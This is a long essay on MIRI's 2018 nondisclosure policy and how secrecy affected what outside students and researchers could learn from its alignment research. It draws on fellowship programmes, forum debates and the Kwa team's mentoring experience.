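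Infra-Bayesianism is about agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent begins with a list of possible environments and gives each a probability, but it is usually guaranteed to learn only if the true environment is on the list. No agent smaller than the world can list every detailed possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore use hypotheses that leave some things open. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero without predicting the others. The agent judges each action by how it would do in the worst case the hypothesis allows, and chooses the action that does best.

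Kosoy said that this opened the way to applying learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve from its data, to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it. Her work gives a student a result and a large research programme, but it requires far more mathematics than the fixed point exercises do.

### The Summer Fellows Program

MIRI and CFAR held the 2018 session from 27 June to 14 July. Their announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, offered CFAR's training in reasoning and practice in technical research with MIRI's researchers. MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. The growing secrecy of 2017 and early 2018 evidently had not deterred many people, but applicants that year did not yet know about the formal policy.

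Six research interns also attended, as part of a ten-week stay at MIRI. They worked mostly on the tiling agents problem, the question of when an agent can trust its successors. Some also wrote clearer explanations of early research on subsystem alignment, or extended Demski's work on decision theory. MIRI said that it had recently made substantial progress on tiling and would probably publish the details later in the year. In May 2019, Soares's paper on the subject was still forthcoming.

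CFAR and MIRI held the programme's fifth session from 9 to 24 August 2019 in Bodega Bay, California, with free food and lodging. By then the nondisclosure policy had been in force for nine months. The two organisations promised a broad grounding in MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research on open questions with MIRI staff. The session included more mathematics than the AIRCS workshops and was aimed more at people interested in embedded agency.

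The organisers had four overlapping aims. They wanted participants to understand their own thinking and correct for its biases, and to notice gaps in arguments, particularly about the future of AI. They also wanted participants to learn why leading researchers disagreed and to be able to judge proposals for aligning AI. The last aim was for participants to be able to "locate a good question, sniff out promising threads" and work well with others. This is very close to what the field means by research taste, so MIRI was still trying to teach it directly to people it had not hired.

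*AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) records that on 22 August the organisers gave participants a day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum about ideas they had been considering. They wrote 34 posts in less than 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1*. A similar day in July 2018 had produced 28. Both events left a public record of participants' first attempts, which other researchers could read and criticise.

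Some of the authors continued this research. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists posts by Daniel Herrmann, who started a MIRIx group in Irvine, California, the following year, and by Joar Skalse, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization". Alex Appel, a MIRI summer intern and contractor in 2018, wrote several posts on decision theory and embedded world-models. Two years later Appel was developing infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy and had co-written the revised version of another of Kosoy's papers for the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Appel is the clearest example of somebody who learned this research at MIRI and then helped to extend it, although MIRI's reports do not show how much Kosoy taught him directly.

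Donald Hobson, who had complained that Soares's analysis left out future trainees, was one of the authors in 2019. He began a series on logical counterfactuals, the question of what would follow if a mathematical statement had a different truth value. The programme had evidently helped at least one of the trainees he was worried about, but it could take only a few dozen people a year.

John Wentworth wrote at least five of the 34 posts. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlighted two of them, one on embedded agency and one in which he set out to show that a market of traders can represent any logical inductor. He could hardly have developed five ideas from nothing in a day, or even in two weeks. He had probably arrived with some of the right interests, as Soares said many of MIRI's own staff had. The day's posts are better evidence of the programme's ability to attract productive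 people than of what they learned there.

Daniel Kokotajlo's post "The Commitment Races Problem" is stronger evidence that Demski's way of thinking had passed to someone else. The post is about agents that hurry to bind themselves to a course of action before others can. Demski had talked to Kokotajlo about his own reasons for moving away from his earlier approach to decision theory, and in its 2019 fundraiser MIRI quoted Demski as saying that the post captured "a good chunk" of those reasons.

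MIRI was considering a shorter format for the 2020 session. But in March the pandemic led it to move most of its operations to more rural areas and rely more on remote work, and its end-of-year update does not mention a summer session. The pandemic is the most likely explanation for the session's apparent absence that year, since a two-week residential retreat would have been difficult to hold. The pandemic does not explain why MIRI's other training remained reduced. In a June 2022 note on his reading guide, Soares said that MIRI was hiring less and was not running AIRCS workshops. He also advised newcomers to start with the field guide, according to the copy of the note in Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*.

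An organiser at CFAR said AIRCS had not resumed mainly because MIRI had ended the research programmes it was recruiting for. Ending them may also have weakened MIRI's interest in the summer programme, but less directly, since that programme served mathematical research that MIRI was still doing.

### Learning from an unrepresentative sample

Kosoy discussed the nondisclosure policy in a comment on a review of AI alignment organisations. She disclosed that MIRI funded her research and said that her opinions were her own. She wrote that the policy had "no direct effect on me". Both before and after its introduction, she used her own judgement about what to publish and made the vast majority of her work public. If she thought a line of research would increase the danger from AI, she did not pursue it. The work she kept private was mostly early ideas that she never developed.

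Her funding gave her a reason to defend MIRI, but she was describing her own practice, and her many public papers and posts support her account. Her statement covers only what the policy required of her, and leaves open whether colleagues at MIRI could tell her less than before.

MIRI said in 2020 that most of its programmes besides the 2017 directions were also nondisclosed by default. It published some of this work, but warned that the public part was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

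A student who relied on the public research could therefore get a mistaken idea of what MIRI valued. If Soares was right that most deep insights were only probably safe to share, MIRI's researchers would have published few of the ideas they cared about most. The student would see much elegant mathematics but almost none of the software experiments that had most excited MIRI's leaders, and might conclude that MIRI judged a problem mainly by whether it had a clean formal solution.

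But MIRI's mathematicians may not have shared a single research taste for him to learn. MIRI said in 2019 that its more mathematical research tended to follow "individual models and research taste", and that it did not expect everyone to see the problem the same way. A MIRI staff member later described "Embedded Agency" as Garrabrant and Demski's own take on agent foundations. Someone who wants to work with Kosoy needs to understand how she chooses problems, and her published work is a good sample of those choices, whether or not it resembles the rest of MIRI's.

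Demski also let readers see some of his judgement. Around December 2018 he stopped treating learning and decision-making as separate problems and moved towards an approach similar to Kosoy's, and he published an explanation of the change. In 2020 he picked out three of his posts because he thought they showed an important shift in perspective, even though one of them might look like a mere explanation of an older result. Anyone could read about Demski's change, whereas Jessica Taylor remembered a rule from 2017 that would have stopped newcomers from asking a colleague about one like it.

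Demski also worked in secret, so his public work was an incomplete guide to his research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He thought some research should remain private, but that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback loops of public research. Some people at MIRI disagreed. His view deserves weight because he had done both kinds of research, though he offered it as an impression and did not compare specific projects.

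### After MIRI closed the team

MIRI scaled back its 2017 directions in 2020 but continued its agent foundations research. It ended that research in 2024, after making policy and communications its main focus. MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant, Demski and others on the team would leave at the end of June to become independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that its work would produce significant results in time. Senior leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it raise its own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI did not mention secrecy among its reasons.

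In the comments, a supporter said he had first thought the decision was a bad mistake but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise money and set their own agendas. He was helping them look for such an organisation, but they had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Another commenter thought they should not try too hard to agree, and that an organisation hosting individual researchers would be a better start. Without MIRI, the researchers had no shared office where a summer intern could find them.

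By August, Demski had no job and was asking readers to fund him through monthly donations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue much as before, and he planned to concentrate on tiling agents. He wanted to learn when AI systems would preserve safety-relevant properties in their successors, and when people could justifiably trust an AI system. He also hoped to make more of his research video calls public, and said his first experiments had gone well. A student watching one of these calls could see him consider an idea and reject it, which outsiders had rarely seen while he was at MIRI.

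Kosoy's research also continued to attract students. In a mid-year report, ALTER (2024), a nonprofit in Israel, described recent work by MATS scholars on haggling between infra-Bayesian agents and on the time a simple kind of machine needs for its computations. MATS, which had begun with Hubinger as its only mentor, had become a route into some of the most mathematical research to come out of MIRI. ALTER was separating this research from its own activities and hoped that a new British government funding programme would support mathematical work on AI. These accounts date from 2024 and do not show how much of the mentoring continued in 2025 and 2026.

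## What outside researchers could and could not learn

After Soares announced the nondisclosure policy, Charlie Steiner tried to guess what MIRI might be building. In a LessWrong comment under *On MIRI's new research directions*, he wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He doubted that a different design could make a system that classifies pictures of cats simple, but thought a designer might divide it into reusable units, each small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them. The guess was sensible, since MIRI had said it wanted transparency by design. Nobody from MIRI told him in the thread whether he was right.

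Over the next few years, outside researchers who wanted to build on MIRI's work could read "Embedded Agency" and the theories that Garrabrant and Kosoy published later. They also knew in general terms what MIRI wanted from its software, but not which designs it had tried or why it had abandoned any of them.

### First reactions

John Maxwell criticised the announcement's use of the word "optimization". In machine learning, it nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its environment to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. Soares had expected to lose useful comments of this kind. Maxwell could make this one because the announcement discussed the concept openly, but he couldn't check whether the same confusion had affected the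 private software.

Ben Pace thought the policy was bad for building a field but supported it because it would help researchers focus. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone for three years in the 1940s and believed he had learned in that time to rely on his own judgement. This is a good argument for leaving researchers undisturbed, but it doesn't solve the problem for people who wanted to learn from them in the meantime.

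David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because the discussion could give bad actors ideas. He agreed with Soares that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real drawback.

Outsiders also had reason to expect more secrecy elsewhere. Axios pointed out that OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

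All of these people were reacting to a policy they had only just heard about. Even TurnTrout's worry about duplicating MIRI's insights in his dissertation concerned a possible future problem.

### Doubts among MIRI's supporters

A reviewer who assessed AI safety organisations every year to help donors had been impressed by MIRI's past research. In his 2018 review he wrote that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, apart from a few pieces such as "Embedded Agency", and that he found this very awkward to deal with.

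The reviewer's worry about newcomers came from his view of how the field grows. He thought that researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people who enjoy solving them. They solve some of the problems, which gives the field prestige and attracts more people. An organisation that hides both its problems and its solutions contributes to neither step. He feared that hiding the best research would make the whole field look unproductive and unattractive to potential researchers. He also knew of a 2010 case in which MIRI had decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether people there had forgotten about it.

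The reviewer repeated these concerns a year later, and a commenter on LessWrong replied at length. The commenter was outside MIRI but still trusted its research, and expected its staff to be working much as before, with more direction than a few years earlier. But he had mixed feelings about the policy and thought it was not very helpful for the wider intellectual environment or for recruitment.

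The commenter worried most about public discussion of the danger from AI. He thought people in the field understood the good reasons for secrecy but had no plan for keeping the discussion going once well-informed people stopped saying what they thought. He expected this to prevent many unforeseen benefits. He relied heavily on MIRI's annual reports and a few published results to judge its progress. If Soares had not commented in the latest fundraiser on the private research, the commenter would have felt he had to act as though a large part of MIRI didn't exist. He wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results, such as Soares's solution to the tiling agents problem.

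But he doubted that secrecy had ended much outside checking, because most of academia and industry had never been interested. A few outsiders, including Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with the open research, and he was sad that they couldn't do the same with the current work. He remembered Christiano and Dai mostly saying that they didn't see why MIRI's approach would succeed, and he thought they probably wouldn't have gone on to prove it wrong.

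He also believed that MIRI's core researchers were as willing as before to talk to people like Christiano. He said he was open to hearing otherwise from researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI who used to learn a lot from such conversations and no longer could. This was only his impression, and he did not claim to have asked them. His criticisms are more persuasive than his reassurances because he was inclined to think well of MIRI. But his criticisms were about the health of the field, and he didn't claim to have lost a project of his own.

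### When two groups try the same approach

Around 2022, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who was trying to find a way into full-time alignment research complained that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, what had failed, or how. Yudkowsky had linked to some papers on corrigibility that he considered failures, but the writer knew of no detailed accounts of what had gone wrong with MIRI's approaches. Other researchers therefore could not learn from MIRI's mistakes or check whether they really were mistakes. The writer thought this left them to repeat the errors or trust MIRI blindly.

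Suppose a group spends a year building a learning system out of small, readable parts like the ones Steiner imagined. The system never learns anything useful, and the group keeps the result private. If a second group has the same idea a year later, it could repeat the work without knowing that the first attempt failed.

If the first group failed because any part simple enough to read is too simple for the task, the second group will run into the same obstacle and lose a year. If the first group had published a page explaining the obstacle instead of keeping it secret, the second might have checked the reasoning in a month.

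But the first group may have been wrong, perhaps because its code contained an error or it gave up too early. A second group that has heard nothing will try the approach with fresh code and may find that it works. If it had heard only that the approach had failed, it might never have started.

Suppose one failure in ten is a mistake of this kind, and any group that retries the approach will discover the mistake. Over ten such cases, a second group that knows nothing about the first group's work spends 120 months retrying the approaches and recovers one good one. If it hears only that each approach failed, and believes it, it saves the 120 months but loses the good approach. If it gets a full explanation each time, it spends ten months checking the reasons and twelve retrying the good approach, for a total of 22 months. Silence can therefore be better than a bare report of failure, but in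 this example a full explanation is much better than either. The advantage shrinks if the explanations are so persuasive that the second group misses the mistakes.

In the discussion of the announcement, Maxwell suggested that several independent AI safety teams could protect each other against errors. He quoted an account of how NASA has three teams write software to the same specification. The spacecraft takes a majority vote when the programs disagree, because different teams are unlikely to make the same error in the same place.

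The NASA arrangement works because something compares the three answers. If MIRI kept a failure secret and an outside group later published the same one, only MIRI could compare them. MIRI would learn that others had reached its conclusion independently. The outside group would not know that it had confirmed MIRI's result, or how much confidence to place in its own. Independent teams also help little when an approach fails for a mathematical reason, since they will all fail for the same reason.

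An explanation of a failure can also reveal much of the design behind it, so MIRI might not have thought it safe to publish even one page. Soares knew that withholding results could lead to duplicated work. He wanted MIRI to be able to decide who should see each result, and mentioned other closed safety groups as possible recipients. A private message to the second group would have saved most of its year, but to send one, MIRI would have needed to know that the group existed and what it was planning.

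Secrecy can also keep outsiders from trying ideas they think have already failed. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that people were afraid to suggest strange ideas, partly because they imagined that MIRI had already tried them and kept the failure secret. If he was right, outsiders passed over some ideas that perhaps nobody had tested. But he was describing what he believed about other people, and he gave no example of an idea that someone had abandoned for this reason.

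### Whether misread papers show that little was lost

Soares had argued that outsiders would lose little, because readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood the reasons for the research. He thought they "weren't drawing a lot of benefit from my current ramblings anyway." He wrote that withholding the research would have felt like a much greater loss if the rest of the world had been as confused and worried about the same questions as MIRI was.

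A reader can use a theorem well without understanding why someone proved it, so the conclusion doesn't follow for every kind of benefit. It is more convincing for research taste, because a student who wants to choose problems as Soares does has to know why he chose these ones. But people could have misread the papers either because writing conveys such reasons poorly or because the papers didn't explain them, as Soares admitted of his own. In the first case MIRI could stop publishing without students losing much, but in the second it should have explained more.

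The LessWrong commenter's experience supports both explanations to some extent. He recalled MIRI's researchers working for about four years on problems he didn't understand, and thought he had wasted most of the time he spent trying to follow them. He also remembered MIRI preparing a large number of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly formed around them, and hardly anyone reading or building on them. So he didn't mind if MIRI took another three or four years before it tried to explain itself again. These recollections strongly support Soares's explanation. But he also felt that he more or less understood the problems once Garrabrant and Demski had explained them in writing, in "Embedded Agency".

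The donors' reviewer also found "Embedded Agency" very intuitive, but thought little of it would be new to someone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible publications. If so, persistent readers could have learned most of it from those publications, and the new introduction mainly saved them effort. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that writing cannot teach this material.

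In 2019, academic philosophers published two critiques of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice developed at MIRI. The reviewer thought their criticisms rather missed the point. But he was convinced by their argument that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticising, and he suspected that secrecy had worsened the researchers' isolation from academia. MIRI pointed out in response that a leading philosophy journal had accepted one of its papers on decision theory. Capable people on both sides had misunderstood each other's writing, perhaps because they rarely talked, and they probably had something to learn from each other.

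When some people who read drafts of the announcement missed important points, Soares tried to clarify as many as he could, which made the text very long. He could have done the same for MIRI's research, but it would have taken time from the few people able to do that research. His stronger argument is therefore that MIRI couldn't spare the time to teach outsiders. That may well have been true, but it doesn't imply that outsiders had little to gain.

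### Whom the invitation helped

People who already knew someone at MIRI could most easily take up Soares's invitation to get in touch or join the team, since they could write to that person. Strangers could contact Buck Shlegeris, but the AIRCS workshops were open only to people he judged to be "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". Soares wanted people with the abilities of a very good Google programmer. He did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

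These terms worked well for a talented programmer without academic credentials who could move to Berkeley. They were less useful to a doctoral student who wanted to stay in another country and needed to know whether MIRI had already tried his idea. He could describe it in an email, but MIRI might be unable to answer without revealing private results, and even a refusal could reveal something. An established researcher such as Christiano had more to offer in a conversation, and MIRI had more experience to judge whether it could trust him.

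MIRI did make time for some outsiders. In 2018 the donors' reviewer thanked its staff for being very generous with their time in helping him understand their work. He had thanked them in much the same words a year earlier, so the announcement doesn't seem to have made them less approachable. Even with their help, he still found MIRI very hard to assess.

### What researchers said they had lost

None of these people said that MIRI's secrecy made them change subjects, repeat its work or give up. Others may have said so, but such statements are hard to find.

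In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a discussion from September 2022, an independent researcher described a related problem. Someone wants to start a project that touches on how to make AI more capable, but can't find any related alignment research. He doesn't know whether nobody has tried the idea or others have kept their results private, and he hesitates to ask in public in case he draws attention to something dangerous. The researcher proposed a central, private hub where anyone could submit questions or papers but few could read them. The people with access would watch for overlapping projects and offer guidance.

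Its author then asked about a dozen people in the field what they thought. They said it might be useful if it became popular, but it didn't seem to solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was keen to coordinate it. Another researcher objected that the problem belonged to the field as a whole, so asking people about their own difficulties would miss it. He pointed out that at least three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about it.

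*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* says that its author dropped a few lines of research because his own ideas might be dangerous, not because MIRI was hiding anything. A beginner in the same discussion wanted feedback so that he wouldn't waste time on useless directions, but he didn't know whom he could safely ask. MIRI's old forum might have helped him, at least with ideas that were safe to discuss in public. But he asked for a mentor and didn't mention wanting MIRI's results.

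In January 2023, the researcher who had objected asked whether private research had already made independent safety research ineffective, and said he thought it mostly had. He mentioned MIRI's policy and OpenAI's decision to stop publishing details of its work. One of his concerns was that outsiders would study outdated models and reach conclusions that didn't hold for newer ones. Releasing MIRI's private research would not have solved that problem. Another commenter reported hearing that MIRI's confidentiality rules were fairly paralysing for some people, but didn't say who they were or whether they worked at MIRI.

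The lack of direct testimony is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. An outside researcher who repeated one of MIRI's failed experiments could not have known unless MIRI told him. Someone who looked at the field in 2019, found few open problems and took another job would have had little reason to write about it on LessWrong. MIRI's own researchers could more easily notice duplication, because they could compare outsiders' published work with their own private attempts.

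## What MIRI later said about the undisclosed research

Between 2018 and 2020, outside researchers had to judge MIRI's private research mainly by what Soares said about it at the end of each year. In December 2019 he expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus.

### Steady progress in 2019

In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He said he felt less confused each week than the week before. He described how he and his colleagues would run into a difficulty, work on it for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about something the wrong way.

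As an example, Soares said they might notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Separate pieces of their frameworks would then turn out to be the same, and the frameworks would become simpler. He admitted that this description was extremely abstract.

He was disappointed to have spent so much of the time clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks, because he had expected more exciting results by then. MIRI pointed out that sizeable results in this kind of research can be years apart. It was optimistic that more staff would speed up the work, and was raising $1 million partly to hire them.

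Soares was being frank, since it is awkward to admit disappointment in a fundraiser. But readers had no way to check his sense of progress. Researchers who simplify a framework will probably feel less confused even if it never helps anyone align an AI system. If MIRI had published the work, readers could have considered whether the problems were worth solving.

### The decision to stop

In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares said that the private project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the domain was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed.

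They had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly. Soares thought the alignment field had a deadline, the arrival of AI with roughly human abilities. If a project was very unlikely to meet it, he preferred to give up and look for one that had a real chance. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the projects and thought they might rescue the work by finding and correcting mistakes in their approach.

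Some of the staff who had worked on the project were leaving because MIRI was moving away from research that particularly suited them. Others were trying to rescue the project, and still others had moved on to different experiments. MIRI continued to support the 2017 directions on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. A staff member later explained that MIRI would put everything it had into an idea with significant hope, and would make sure that even an idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding. In late 2020 MIRI had concluded that the 2017 directions were progressing too slowly to offer significant hope, though they might still have deserved some funding. This account does not explain why progress had been slow.

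MIRI partly credited the decision to how its researchers lived during the pandemic. Many had moved to quieter areas in groups that lived and worked together. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 research. A junior researcher in one of these groups could have watched senior colleagues lose confidence in an approach and asked them why.

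### What a student could learn from the verdict

Students outside MIRI learned only that the project had largely failed. Soares did not choose between his three possible causes, so students could not tell whether to attempt similar research. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, another team could reasonably try again. If the problem was the difficulty of the domain, a new attempt might need far more people or time. If the theory was flawed, students would have good reason to avoid it.

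Even if he had settled on one cause, he would have left out most of what a student needs to learn research taste. In December 2019 MIRI was still planning to expand its research team, but a year later some of its staff were leaving. Experienced people had changed their minds during that year. A student cannot practise making such decisions after hearing only the outcome, and would want to know which results changed the researchers' minds and which setbacks they had at first considered minor.

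Readers could still learn that MIRI's leaders chose projects by comparing the pace of the research with the time they thought was left before advanced AI, and that they were willing to drop a theory some of them still found promising. A student who expects advanced AI soon can make the same comparison for their own work.

People may also conclude too much from a verdict given without details. A LessWrong commenter who considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment complained that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people took it to mean that all research of that kind was doomed. Much of the agent foundations research was public, so they could have examined it before deciding. Much less was available on the 2017 directions.

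MIRI's later summaries add little detail about the research. In its history of itself, MIRI lists "engineering-heavy" research directions under 2017. Under 2020, it reports slow progress at MIRI and in the field, and growing pessimism among its leaders. The December 2020 update is more detailed, but it doesn't describe any designs or experiments from the project either. MIRI may have written a technical account for its own staff or published one somewhere less prominent, but a student who relied on its main reports would not learn what MIRI had built.

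### Soares's private project with junior researchers

Soares later mentored another private project, and this time the junior researchers described the experience publicly. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discussed the year Kwa spent at MIRI from September 2022. Bird Concept and Raemon are the LessWrong usernames of his two interviewers. Three of his teammates, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, added their own views and disagreed with him on several points.

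The team began by studying the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. It ended up studying how idealised agents think when they pursue goals. Soares spent about one week in six with the team, talking to its members for around four hours a day.

Soares did not share most of his detailed models with the team, because the models were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. By Kwa's account, he thought that good researchers could do well without the models, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them. As Kwa understood the rules, team members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project but could share their own freely. But they had joined to absorb his way of thinking, so they often could not tell whether an idea was his or theirs. They would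 have had to discuss at length which ideas something came from before sharing it, and this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

Soares later commented that he had left these decisions to Hebbar's judgement and had perhaps failed to make this clear to the others. The team may therefore have been more secretive than he required.

Someone replying in the comments gave very rough estimates of the danger. They saw a 15 percent chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build more powerful AI. If it would, they saw perhaps a 15 percent chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50 percent chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without. Earlier in the project, they would have put the first figure at 45 percent, which triples both results. Even a modest risk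 of this kind could outweigh the project's benefits if an inexperienced team had little chance of a major success.

Under this reasoning, a mentor who shares dangerous ideas only with people likely to succeed will share the fewest with beginners, who most need help. Kwa argued that his team should have been told more because it was stuck, which meant that its ideas were probably not very dangerous and that mentoring would have been more useful. He thought it more likely than not that full access to Soares's models would have made the project more successful.

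Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the team's results but said he had learned to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares was trying to teach. He had more trouble with Soares's way of starting research, which was to find two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible. Kwa became better at analysing these conflicts mathematically, but how Soares found them remained "pretty mysterious" to him.

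Gillen, who joined in May 2023, had learned more in the previous six months than in any other period of his life. He thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable, and he especially valued Soares reviewing the team's research in the last few months and pointing out when it was going wrong. Barnett thought he had gained an understanding of the alignment problem that nobody could really get from MIRI's public writing, but that the team had lost months on questions Soares did not find promising. He guessed that Soares had kept quiet either to test the team's research taste or because he thought telling people what to do goes badly.

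Secrecy was only part of the problem. Soares said afterwards that he had been reluctant to give the group much attention when Hebbar asked him to mentor it, and that they had settled for occasional meetings. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be more demanding for him. Kwa also mentioned that the team was inexperienced and that Soares was difficult to communicate with. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought people had misunderstood something, which made the team less willing to disagree with him.

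Gillen's description of one attempt shows that a short explanation can teach a lot. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The agent could sometimes replace part of the network with a more detailed version without changing its goal. Barnett pointed out that the agent could not plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix this, they found that the agent had to model its own future planning, a problem similar to those that had motivated logical induction.

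Many of the difficulties remained, and Gillen did not claim to have discovered anything new to the field. But readers can see why he began with that model, which objection made him change it, and why he came to respect MIRI's older research. Soares's 2020 statement does not include a comparable account of the engineering project.

### What people took with them

Former staff can also take the judgement they gained on a private project to their next job and use it without revealing any results. For example, someone who has seen an approach fail may ask a question that saves a new colleague from the same mistake.

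In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on MIRI's private research, talked to Kwa's team about its work. His main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' ideas for it to expect many easy discoveries. Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had heard the criticism earlier. He did not say whether it drew on Shlegeris's time at MIRI, and an experienced outsider might have made the same point. But the team's caution about talking to other researchers had made it less likely to hear such criticism in time.

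Other former MIRI researchers are easier to trace but tell us less about the failed research. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* describes Evan Hubinger as an Anthropic researcher, but his work at MIRI had been mostly public. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter complained that the agent foundations researchers still had no institutional home, but their field was separate from the 2017 engineering programme. The people who were leaving because of the change of direction may have understood the failure best, but MIRI's 2020 update did not name them.

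Kwa and his teammates drew different conclusions from Soares's mentoring. Kwa planned to look for projects with better feedback in interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and in control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Gillen wanted to keep working on conceptual problems and to publish the parts of his models that he considered valuable and safe. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started in June and credited the mentoring for it. Barnett was trying to work out what he believed, and wondered whether technical alignment was too hard and whether he should turn to communications and politics.

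These were only plans, but they suggest that the team did not end up with a single research taste. Hebbar observed that someone may have a good enough sense of an informal problem to work on it but be unable to pass that sense on. If this is true of the engineers who left in 2020, their new colleagues may benefit from their advice without learning to reach the same judgements, and students who never meet them won't get the advice at all.

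### Whether secrecy caused the failure

Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, though it could have contributed to two of them. An outside mathematician might have found a flaw in the theory before MIRI spent three years on it, and an outside engineer might have noticed that MIRI was carrying out the work badly. Abram Demski's impression that secret research was significantly slower also suggests the policy did some damage.

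There is second-hand evidence that secrecy between colleagues also caused trouble. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, one of the interviewers and Kwa had both heard former MIRI employees complain about being asked to build something without knowing its purpose. An engineer in that position would struggle to choose between two designs, because the better one depends on the purpose. Neither man said which projects the complaints were about or when the employees had worked there, so we can't tell whether this secrecy contributed to the failure that MIRI announced in 2020.

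MIRI's public research is a reason to doubt that secrecy was the main reason the undisclosed research failed. The agent foundations team had published much of its work for years, but Soares and Yudkowsky still came to doubt that it would produce significant results in time. The two programmes were too different for a proper comparison, and the same people judged both. Still, a small team trying to replace the foundations of machine learning would probably have failed under most publication rules.

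Secrecy could have sped up the research, as Soares intended, and still kept students from learning why it failed. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because MIRI's own reports lack a clear explanation of the failure. Secrecy is not the only possible reason for this, since explaining a failure well takes time and MIRI had other priorities by 2024.

### Later remarks on secrecy

Early in 2024 MIRI explained why it now expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss the danger. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change in priorities because she believed research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium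 to long term. She wanted MIRI to do more technical work to support regulation. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though MIRI still supported some of this research.

MIRI no longer had much reason to explain its old research, since the people it most wanted to reach did not need to understand it. A member of its communications staff gave the example of reporters who ask why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI, and said that answering them requires no research background. The staff member acknowledged that MIRI had historically not communicated its research very well, partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose" and partly because communicating is hard. The phrase "were/are" suggests that at least some of the secrecy continued. The staff member hoped to improve technical communication but said it was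 not the highest priority.

The subject came up again during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, when a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader suggested that MIRI could describe even its dangerous projects in general terms, such as the kind of project and the hours spent on it. A MIRI employee replied that people might slightly overestimate how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had adopted nondisclosure for that reason, but it avoided publishing complete lists so that it could try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively.

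The employee's remark suggests that MIRI might not have published a full account of its failures even if it had dropped the nondisclosure policy. It does not show that secrecy did students little harm, because the employee was talking about reports to donors.

When the reader asked which projects had failed, the employee named a research push in 2020 and 2021, saying it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates do not match the 2017 directions well, so the employee may have meant the last phase of that work or something else. Speaking personally, the employee drew the lessons that a project needs someone with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller and clearer projects work out more often. The employee apologised that this felt "sort of useless". The advice applies to almost any ambitious project and would not teach a student how to choose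 an approach to alignment.

MIRI's governance researchers have continued to publish. *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter from MIRI, reports that they had six new papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The latest items on MIRI's blog are also about governance and public outreach. These sources don't establish whether nondisclosure is still the default for the alignment research MIRI supports.
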